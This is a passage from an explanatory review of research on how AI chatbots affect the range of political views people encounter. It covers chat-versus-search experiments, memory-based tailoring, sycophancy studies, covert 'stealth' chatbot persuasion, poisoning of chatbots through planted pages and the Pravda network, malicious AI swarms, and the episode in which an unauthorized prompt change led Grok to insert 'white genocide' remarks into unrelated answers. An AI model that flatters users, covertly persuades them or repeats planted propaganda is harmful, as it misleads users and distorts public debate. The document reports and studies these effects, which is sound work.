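A ranked feed shows many posts by different people, even if most of them agree. A chatbot writes one answer, and the user doesn't see the sources or points it left out. The user's view can narrow because of a one-sided question, the chatbot's choice of sources, how it summarizes them, the details it has stored about the user, or sycophancy. But an answer that presents both sides can broaden the view of someone who would otherwise have clicked only on links they agreed with.

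### Chat compared with web search

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reported the first experiments on this question. In the first, 115 Americans researched universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement) or student debt relief, and then wrote a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine and others a chatbot based on GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. In the second, another 148 people used a chatbot that favoured either the view they already held or the opposite one.

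The first two rows of the table show the share of queries or sentences that supported the person's existing view, minus the share that opposed it.

| Measure | Web search | Neutral chatbot | Agreeing chatbot | Disagreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of queries | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| One-sidedness of essays | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Shift towards a more extreme view (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
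| Extra agreement with a new article on their own side (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |

People using the neutral chatbot asked more one-sided questions than people using the search engine. Each person sent only about 3.5 queries, so the gap was about half a query per person. The chatbot users' stated attitudes did not change, and their essays were no more one-sided. But when they later read one new article from each side, they favoured their own side's article more than the search group did.

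People's queries also show only part of how selective they are. In the search group, about 58% of the partisan articles people opened agreed with them. Chatbot users spent about 60% of their reading time on answers that agreed with them. They may therefore have done more of their selecting when asking and less when clicking, without being much more selective overall. That would fit the British trials in which chatbot users learned about as much as people who searched the web.

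The agreeing chatbot had a clearer effect on queries, and its effect on attitudes narrowly missed statistical significance. The disagreeing chatbot hardly changed what people asked, though the people who used it wrote more balanced essays. People noticed the disagreeing chatbot's slant but rated the agreeing one as hardly more biased than the neutral one.

### Narrow questions

Some participants put their opinions into their questions. One asked about student debt after calling American college "disgusting overpriced and greedy". But people also ask narrow questions without meaning to. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, people wrote a search term on one of six topics, and between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned to one side, depending on the topic. The terms tended to match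 what people already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). In another study, people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed.

To test how much a query's wording matters, the researchers randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The answers acknowledged the other side, but the two groups still ended up 0.50 SD apart on nuclear energy and 0.53 SD apart on both petrol prices and crime rates. In separate studies with Google, the gap was larger on nuclear energy (1.39 SD), about the same on petrol prices (0.54 SD) and smaller on crime rates (0.29 SD).

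In everyday use the effect should be much smaller, because most people don't ask such one-sided questions. When people wrote their own Google searches about caffeine, the direction of their search terms accounted for only about 7% of the link between their beliefs before and after searching. A second search did not help people move away from their earlier beliefs, although that test had only 130 participants.

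A company could reduce the problem by changing how its chatbot answers. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental ability. Half received the most relevant answer, and half received a balanced answer of similar length. Those who received the balanced answer ended up with beliefs about 0.4 SD more positive than the other group's, and people rated both kinds of answer as equally useful and relevant. The experiment did not test whether the new beliefs were more accurate.

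A chatbot also gives its users no overview of what they could ask about. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) describes a commercial rather than political experiment in which 362 people in New York and New Jersey were asked to choose a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000. People using only chat searched an average of 1.10 of the catalogue's three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.87 for people using menus and filters and 1.62 for people who had both. Chat users also made about twice as many searches as menu users for things that were not in the catalogue.

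People who started with no particular event in mind did worse with chat, valuing the event they chose about $16 less than similar people who used filters. People who knew what they wanted did about equally well with either tool. Newer AI models did no better than an older one. The filter menu showed what was available and let people change category with one click, whereas chat users had to think of another category and type a new message.

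The same thing could happen in politics, since people cannot ask about an argument they have never heard of. But the software in this experiment was built to return the events closest to each request. An ordinary chatbot can bring up an opposing argument unprompted, so the result may overstate how much chatbots narrow what people find when they research politics.

### Sources, summaries and news digests

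Even if the question is neutral, the choice of sources can slant the answer. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), a study of search results and AI-generated podcasts on controversial topics, cites evidence that search results overrepresenting one viewpoint can shift people's attitudes. The highlighted answers that some search engines show on the results page can do the same. A chatbot's reply goes further than a highlighted answer, often replacing the list of links.

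Adding links to sources may not undo the narrowing. In Sharma and colleagues' first experiment, people asked equally one-sided questions whether or not the chatbot's answers included links. The slanted chatbots in the second experiment used one-sided documents and were also told to favor one side, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

A summary can narrow what readers see even when the sources are balanced. Suppose seven of ten articles report that a policy worked and three report that it failed in rural areas. A one-sentence summary saying that the policy generally worked would be accurate but would leave out the rural failures, which matter most to a rural reader.

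A personalized AI news digest combines this risk with the risks of a feed. The software might choose five stories out of fifty, as feed ranking does, and then reduce each to two sentences, as a chatbot does. People who scroll past a headline still learn that the story exists, but digest readers never see the other 45. If the software also chose details to suit each reader, two people could get different facts about the same story.

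There is little experimental evidence on how such digests affect opinions, and some evidence suggests that AI search broadens what people see. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that generative AI search made news readers' collective attention more diverse and increased how much information they had in common. This may not apply to digests, because their readers don't choose what to look up. People who use a search tool may also be more curious than other readers, so the finding depends on how similar the groups were beforehand.

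### Memory and inferred politics

Many chatbots can store details about a user and use them in later conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested whether political details change a chatbot's answers. They gave ChatGPT opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes that were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, without naming a party. They then asked it eight questions on other subjects in new conversations.

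The answers matched the politics that the opinions implied. More of the answers to the Republican profile mentioned "economy" and "local", while more of the answers to the Democratic profile mentioned "democracy" and "global". This happened whether the opinions were in ChatGPT's memory or in the custom instructions, a settings page where users can describe themselves. Without a profile, ChatGPT's answers most resembled those it gave to one version of the Democratic profile.

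The test is only modest evidence because it used three accounts and one model, and ChatGPT's wording varies between attempts. ChatGPT also did not save political opinions to its memory when the researchers simply repeated them up to ten times. It saved a view on abortion only after eight messages that gave reasons and answered its questions, though it stored some later opinions at once.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested several AI systems in 7,500 scripted conversations, in which a simulated user revealed a political identity over seven messages. The systems treated the user's statements both as opinions on the question at hand and as signs of a broader political identity. They could therefore tailor their answers to that identity, but this does not prove that they do.

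A chatbot could tailor its answers to the user's identity or just agree with an opinion the user has stated. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varies identity and stated opinion separately. Agreeing with a stated opinion would mainly affect answers on that topic, but tailoring answers to identity could slant them on subjects the user has never mentioned.

Audits with simulated users cannot show how real people react over time. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had access to the earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had no personal information.

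People noticed the personalization, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it in a final test. Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. Repeated use therefore seems to matter more than personalization, although the study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

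Memory may have led people to reveal more about themselves. The number of personal disclosures rose by about 0.25 per session with the version that had memory, compared with 0.16 with the version that had no personal information. Over months, this could give a chatbot much more personal information to use in tailoring its answers.

A chatbot could also narrow people's views by replacing other advisers. After five days, people who had used the version with memory or the one without personal information felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had a survey profile did not show the same decline with friends and experts. The conversations were not about politics, and the researchers did not measure the range of views people encountered. These results and the small gain from personal data in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments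 suggest that personalization alone has little short-term effect.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

Sycophancy can narrow a person's view even if the model has stored nothing about them, because the question often reveals what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

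The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with people who talked to a non-sycophantic version, those who talked to a sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to make amends, for example by apologizing. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. They did not detectably change with the tone of the replies (warm or neutral) or with whether people thought a human had written them.

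*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects on political opinions. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeing ones highly biased.

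One-sided facts changed people's views, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the evidence that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information. It also suggests that a less flattering chatbot would still polarize people if it selected facts to suit them.

Agreement can also make people more certain without making them more accurate. In one psychology task, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits, when the rule is simply that the numbers increase. Only a sequence that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 3, would reveal the mistake. According to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), evidence from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026)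 suggests that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation in this task.

### Ordinary chatbots can bring people closer together

These experiments show that more sycophancy is worse than less, but they don't show that using an ordinary chatbot is worse than using none. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models in Rathje and colleagues' experiments had no effect on political attitudes. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of chatbot and had no group that made judgements without AI.

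Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, choosing investments and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 SD closer together than similar people who didn't use AI. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 SD. In a separate survey, 82% of 249 researchers had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

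The researchers suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Someone used to hearing eight arguments for their idea and five against would take it as a warning if the chatbot gave seven against. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, as this explanation predicts, but still left them no further apart than people without AI. People who used AI at least weekly also moved closer together than less frequent users did.

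Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. People preferred sycophantic chatbots in the political experiments, but the alternative there was a chatbot that challenged their beliefs. Ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most users want. When the researchers sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models, the replies were on average about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot's.

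This study is the best evidence that ordinary AI advice does not usually polarize people's decisions. It is less informative about gun control or a family quarrel, where people have more reason to defend their position. The study also compared AI advice with no outside advice, so it does not show whether a chatbot brings people closer together than a search engine or a friend would.

### How views can become both narrower and more alike

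If millions of people consult the same few models, their opinions could become more alike. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that companies train models on the combined preferences of many people, fitting the models to an average user who may not exist. If 60% of the people rating answers prefer directness and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct with everyone. Gârbacea recommends personalizing models instead, but accepts that this could create filter bubbles.

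Chatbots, like feeds, can narrow what each person sees while increasing the overlap between what different people see. Suppose there are 20 arguments about a policy, ten on each side. People who do their own reading each come across six at random. A shared chatbot gives everyone the same four, two from each side. A sycophantic chatbot gives each person three arguments for their own side and one against, and it picks each side's arguments in the same order for everyone.

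| Where people get their arguments | Arguments each person sees | Share supporting their own side | Overlap between two people on opposite sides | Arguments that reach anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own reading | 6 | 50% on average | 0.19 on average | All 20, with enough readers |
| A shared, balanced chatbot | 4 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| A shared, sycophantic chatbot | 4 | 75% | 0.33 | 6 |

As with feeds, an overlap of 1 means that two people see exactly the same arguments. With the sycophantic chatbot, each person sees fewer and more one-sided arguments than with their own reading, yet even opponents have more arguments in common. The chatbot would therefore appear to bring people together if a study measured only overlap, and to create echo chambers if it measured only one-sidedness.

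People who see more of the same information won't necessarily agree more, because they can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Even when they agree, they can be wrong. Someone who misses an important argument may still hear it from a friend who reads different sources, but if both use the same chatbot and it leaves the argument out, the friend has probably missed it too.

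## How feed curation and AI persuasion could add to each other

When a person's feed and chatbot both leave out an argument, the opposing argument goes unchallenged, which is one reason to worry about feeds and chatbots together as well as separately. The compounding argument is that curation (the selection of what people see) could make up for the weaknesses of AI persuasion. Curation could steer people towards a topic, which would supply the reach that a chatbot lacks. It could repeat a message for weeks and leave out the counterarguments. It could also make an unusual view look common, so that people adopt it to fit in or take its popularity as evidence that it is true.

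A small model shows why reach matters so much. Suppose that two sides of a debate have equally persuasive chatbots:

net shift = (reach of one side − reach of the other) × effect on those reached

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Side A's reach | Side B's reach | Effect on those reached | Net shift towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reach | 20% | 20% | 5 points | 0 |
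| Equal reach, better chatbots | 20% | 20% | 10 points | 0 |
| Curation cuts B's reach | 20% | 5% | 5 points | 0.75 points |
| Both changes | 20% | 5% | 10 points | 1.5 points |

In this model, the effects of curation and better chatbots multiply. Better chatbots alone cause no net shift if both sides have them and reach equally many people. If curation lets one side reach more people, the net shift is 0.75 points, and doubling the chatbots' effect doubles it to 1.5 points.

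The model assumes that a person who hears both sides ends up where they started, that effects do not fade and that nobody reacts against being persuaded. It also assumes that the two sides have equally good arguments. If A's conversations moved people 6 points and B's moved them 4, equal reach of 20% would still give A a net gain of 0.4 points. The formula leaves out repetition, missing counterarguments and apparent popularity, which, if they work, would increase the effect on each person reached.

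### Evidence for each link

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* provides the best evidence on reach. In the experiment, a chatbot secretly argued about universal basic income. After five weeks, a third of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention the policy. The researchers then put a hand-picked economics story at the top of the daily digest, a list of recent news on each user's home screen. A week later they added suggested conversation topics about economics and money. By the end of the experiment, 60% of the group had seen the chatbot mention the policy, compared with about 40% if exposure had continued at the earlier pace of about 32 new people a week.

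Curation therefore increased reach, but attitudes shifted by only 0.034 SD. If everyone who saw a mention shifted equally, the extra 20 points of reach would account for about 0.01 SD, far too little for the experiment to detect. Every group also got the digest story and the suggested topics, so the experiment can't isolate their effects on opinions.

A ranked feed can also increase reach by keeping people on the platform. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 82% of people who were switched to X's ranked feed kept using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

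There is less evidence on repetition. In the basic-income experiment, people who gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them were no more persuaded, but even they averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks. A feed could show someone the same message several times a day, and the experiment provides little evidence about repetition at that rate.

The same researchers' pilot on social media and mental health comes closest to testing what happens when counterarguments are missing. The slanted chatbot had instructions not to volunteer any harms of social media and to word its web searches to find favourable evidence. The balanced one had to look for evidence on both sides and cite it.

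Most of the slanted chatbot's 0.17 SD effect came from two of the five questions. People became less likely to agree that heavy use harms young people (by 0.18 SD) and that scientists consider social media harmful (by 0.19 SD). They barely changed their minds about whether social media helps people keep in touch or whether to ban it for children under 16. Eight weeks later, agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was still about 0.1 SD lower. One-sided sources could produce this pattern, since people who never see the contrary studies will underestimate how many there are. But the chatbot was both arguing and selecting sources, so the pilot can't separate their effects.

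Withholding counterarguments should matter most for false beliefs, because quick corrections can reverse them. On X, corrections are often slow. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied how people use X's chatbot alongside Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and other users rate. People typically asked Grok to check a post about six hours after it appeared, and Grok usually replied within three minutes. The first note that users rated helpful took a median of 21 hours to appear, and most posts never got one. Grok therefore often answers before there is a helpful note, but it isn't always reliable. Bobek and colleagues cite research in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 54.5% of the time.

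Two laboratory experiments support the idea that apparent agreement changes minds. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2026), 127 people interacted with several AI agents at once. When most of the agents agreed, people changed their opinions faster and became more confident. Dissent from a minority of agents slowed the change. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people resisted AI-generated contributions less as the proportion of agents in their group rose. People may have followed the agents more to conform to what had become typical than because they found it convincing. Neither experiment put fake accounts into a real feed.

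People have some reason to treat agreement as evidence, so faking it could work. Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and expects any stranger to judge such claims correctly 60% of the time. If five strangers independently endorse the claim, each endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5, bringing them to about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. If one operator controls all five accounts, their endorsements should count as only one, and the probability should be 60%.

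### Comparing the sizes of the effects

The two experiments allow a rough comparison between a feed, a chatbot's asides and an open argument.

| What people experienced | Effect | 95% confidence interval | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stealth chatbot for eight weeks | 0.034 SD | 0.00 to 0.07 | Often days or weeks after the last mention |
| X's ranked feed for seven weeks | 0.12 SD | 0.04 to 0.21 | While people were still using the feed |
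| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 | Minutes later |

The feed appears to have had more than three times the effect of the stealth chatbot and a third of the effect of the overt conversation. But the intervals for the feed and the stealth chatbot overlap, so it is uncertain which of the two had the larger effect.

The studies also measured different outcomes. The chatbot studies used three questions about one policy, while the X study combined many questions about policy and current events, so a standard deviation does not mean the same thing in both. The chatbots argued against each person's view, whereas nobody had set X's feed to promote a position. The X result applies only to people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study. Their feeds already contained a lot of politics, while the ordinary chatbot rarely mentioned basic income.

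The timing of the measurements favours the overt conversation. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt conversation's 0.36 SD effect lasted. If it faded as fast as the effect in the experiment on college fees for immigrants, about 0.14 SD would remain after five weeks, close to the effect of X's feed.

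### Companies that own a feed and a chatbot

Elon Musk's companies run both X's feed and Grok, and Meta has built an AI assistant into Instagram. Companies like these are in the best position to combine curation with persuasion, because they control the ranking, the chatbot's instructions and the data on how users respond.

The Grok episode of May 2025 shows how quickly a change to a chatbot's instructions can take effect. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the AI company xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's account on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok added remarks about South Africa to unrelated answers. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and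 then discussed attacks on white farmers.

SpaceDaily reports that one user received a reply from Grok saying its creators at xAI had instructed it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. It also notes that Musk had himself accused South African leaders of promoting genocide against white people. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence, but xAI confirmed that Grok's instructions had changed, without publicly identifying who changed them. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI reversed it and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

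The episode probably failed to persuade people. Users noticed at once, and Grok began deleting the posts after a backlash, though no study appears to have measured whether anyone's opinion changed. Each reply probably had a small audience too. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies in a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. The ranking evidently did little to spread a typical reply, though a few may have spread widely. A company that wanted Grok's replies to reach more people could change the ranking.

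Chatbots can also draw on content from feeds. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a test in which researchers asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. X appeared in Grok's search results for 41% of its answers.

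This doesn't show that posts on X caused Grok's choices, because a model's training can also give it a slant. The researchers used the developer versions of the models and told them not to hedge, and OpenAI objected that the results do not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Still, a company that promotes certain posts in its feed could also change what its chatbot finds.

### Campaigns and planted pages

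Campaigns can change the web pages a chatbot retrieves, though they can't rewrite its instructions. Generative engine optimization means rewriting pages so that they feature more prominently in AI answers. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes how Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him. He published a page of questions and answers on his campaign website. When he checked later, the chatbots' answers connected his background to his policies.

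In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines says that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines has an interest in candidates believing that, because Haines's team at the liberal-leaning organization Run for Something built a tool for influencing those answers. According to NOTUS, a political news site, AI experts don't know exactly how best to shape the answers, and AI companies say they train their models to resist manipulation.

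NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study of how voters use chatbots to learn about candidates and issues. The AI-marketing company Evertune did the study, and a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned it. In one test case, the Georgia Senate race, chatbots repeatedly cited Democrat Jon Ossoff's detailed, clearly labelled policy pages, which gave him an advantage over Republican Mike Collins. But across all the chatbots' answers, the main source was news coverage, which campaigns control much less than their own pages.

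Any advantage may also be short-lived. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) tracked which pages AI systems used for political questions. Some pages came up day after day on stable topics, but the set of pages used for current events changed much faster. All this evidence concerns what chatbots say, and none of it shows that the changed answers won any votes.

Foreign propagandists appear to be trying something similar. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites have few human readers, and researchers suspect that they are meant for the software that collects text for chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions.

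*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much lower rate. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation to four chatbots, repeating each question in two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support the claim. The researchers criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

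All 34 citations came in response to very specific questions, and none to the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite such sites mainly because of "data voids", topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Manipulation could still be involved. Maristany de las Casas (2025) warns in *Talking points* that hostile states may be targeting these gaps. A propagandist can also invent a story that no reliable outlet has covered yet, so the only pages about it are the propagandist's own.

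Chatbots make such pages easy to write. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 websites from one AI-driven influence campaign and found traces of instructions to the AI on 50 of them, including a note that an article had talked about Putin positively. These traces are good evidence of how the campaign produced its text, but not that chatbots repeated it or that readers believed it. The 13-question test also can't show what would happen if companies trained future models on planted pages.

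Lloyd's page and the Pravda citations suggest that planting content works best where a chatbot has little other information. It would be hard to change how a chatbot describes a well-known presidential candidate this way, but easier with a candidate for judge. Voters are especially likely to ask chatbots for help with contests like judicial elections.

### Coordinated AI accounts

Someone who controls neither a feed nor a chatbot could try to influence both with thousands of fake accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. A swarm could post the same view in many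 communities, like its own posts to make them look popular, and test which versions get the best response. It could also fill the web with text that ends up in the training data of future models.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank content and check accounts. Their main historical example is Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes some of the limits of operations run by people, such as their cost and slow pace. But cheaper writing alone would not have given the Russian accounts a wider audience. A swarm of AI-run accounts would also have to get into communities where people did not already agree with it, without the platform detecting it.

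A report that an influence operation used AI does not by itself show that it used a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, distinguishes swarms from accounts that repost messages on a schedule and from people who use AI to run several accounts. The covert Reddit experiment is closer to evidence about swarms in one respect, because its AI-written replies seem to have changed minds in a real forum. But it tested individual arguments, so it gives little evidence about whether a crowd of accounts could fake a consensus.

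### An experiment that varies both

No published experiment appears to have varied curation and AI persuasion separately among the same group of people. The basic-income study came close. If the researchers had given the digest story and suggested topics to a random half of each group, they could have tested whether these features made the stealth chatbot more persuasive.

A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to one of four combinations in an app that has both a feed and a chatbot:

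| | Ordinary chatbot | Persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Balanced feed** | Comparison group | Persuasion alone |
| **One-sided feed** | Curation alone | Both |

Suppose persuasion alone moved people 0.05 SD and curation alone moved them 0.12 SD. If the effects added up, the group that received both would move 0.17 SD. A reliably larger shift would show that each made the other stronger, as the compounding argument predicts. A smaller shift would suggest that the two had mostly persuaded the same people.

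To learn which link was responsible, researchers could use several versions of the one-sided feed. One might only show more posts on the topic, another might repeat a single argument, a third might remove opposing posts and a fourth might make one view look more popular. The researchers would also have to record which arguments each person saw and survey everyone again months later.

Detecting compounding takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect of the chatbot alone, because researchers have to compare two differences. With the same precision per participant as the basic-income study, they would need about 2,600 people to finish, roughly as many as finished that study, to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra shift of 0.10 SD. For an extra shift of 0.034 SD, they would need about 22,500, which would probably be possible only with a platform's help.

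## Can people tell which AI answers to believe?

A slanted answer or a planted web page does little harm if readers know to doubt it. People seldom notice false claims during a persuasive conversation. Most people use chatbots to look things up, not to hear an argument, but they still need to judge which answers to believe.

### Calibration and discernment

The simplest measure of calibration compares a person's average confidence in a set of answers with how many are right:

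overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

If a chatbot gets eight answers out of ten right, a reader whose confidence in its answers averages 80% has an overconfidence of zero. A negative figure means the reader trusts the answers too little.

The average does not show which answers the reader trusted. Discernment is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it with a score called AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the reader was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect discernment, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

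Four imaginary readers judge the same ten answers, eight of them right:

| Reader | Confidence in each right answer | Confidence in each wrong answer | Overconfidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 75% | 100% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Carla | 95% | 20% | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Dev | 50% | 10% | −38 | 42 | 1 |

Ana, Ben and Carla all have the right amount of trust on average, but Ben trusts wrong answers more than right ones. Calibration error is a stricter measure that detects this problem. It groups answers by the reader's confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Ben's calibration error is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 100 = 40. Ana's is zero, even though she cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Dev can tell them apart, but he trusts right answers so little that he will probably ignore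 many of them.

Overconfidence can also shrink without people getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who fully believes every answer is overconfident by 50 percentage points if half the answers are right and by only 5 points if 95% are, but in both cases they believe every wrong answer.

### How often chatbots get the news wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest checks of AI answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Pew Research Center, 81% had some kind of problem. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 45% had a significant issue and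 31% had problems with their sourcing.

These rates cover more than false answers. The companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC lists misattributed material, invented links and an over-confident tone among the errors, so a factually correct answer could still have a problem. The study is more than a year old, and the companies have released several models since.

In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing chatbots on false claims it was about to debunk. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim, put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, and asked it again after publishing their article. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before the article appeared. Most involved pictures or videos. Grok, for instance, identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

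Full Fact does not give the total number of answers, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from its count. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models through a developer channel, and reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the charity's own articles could have helped Gemini answer correctly. OpenAI also objected that the test did not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience.

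Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers more ordinary questions. Staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A few gave contradictory answers over time, so someone who asked only once could get a wrong answer without seeing the contradiction.

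An accurate answer can also come from a source that many readers would reject. Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

### Why breaking news is hard

A model's training data ends months before most people use it, so a chatbot has to search the web to answer questions about this morning's events. A rumour may have spread there before any reliable report exists, and people often ask at this stage, as X users do when they have Grok check a recent post. Pictures are also hard to check, because a model can accurately describe a burning building but have no way to establish where or when someone filmed it.

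Full Fact's second round of questions suggests that reliable coverage helps models correct their mistakes, though not always. Before the charity's article appeared, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Afterwards, all of those models corrected the mistake. But two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as genuine. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

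### What users think the models know

In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, half of the people who had seen AI answers in search results said they trusted them. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, who rated the answers they received at 3.14 out of 5 for trustworthiness. About 81% recalled getting at least one inaccurate answer in the previous month. Most users therefore know that chatbots make mistakes, but such surveys cannot measure whether they recognize the mistakes when they see them.

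*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell which AI answers are right. In the study, 301 Americans read questions with a model's answers and explanations, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability the model computes for its answer, which users normally never see.

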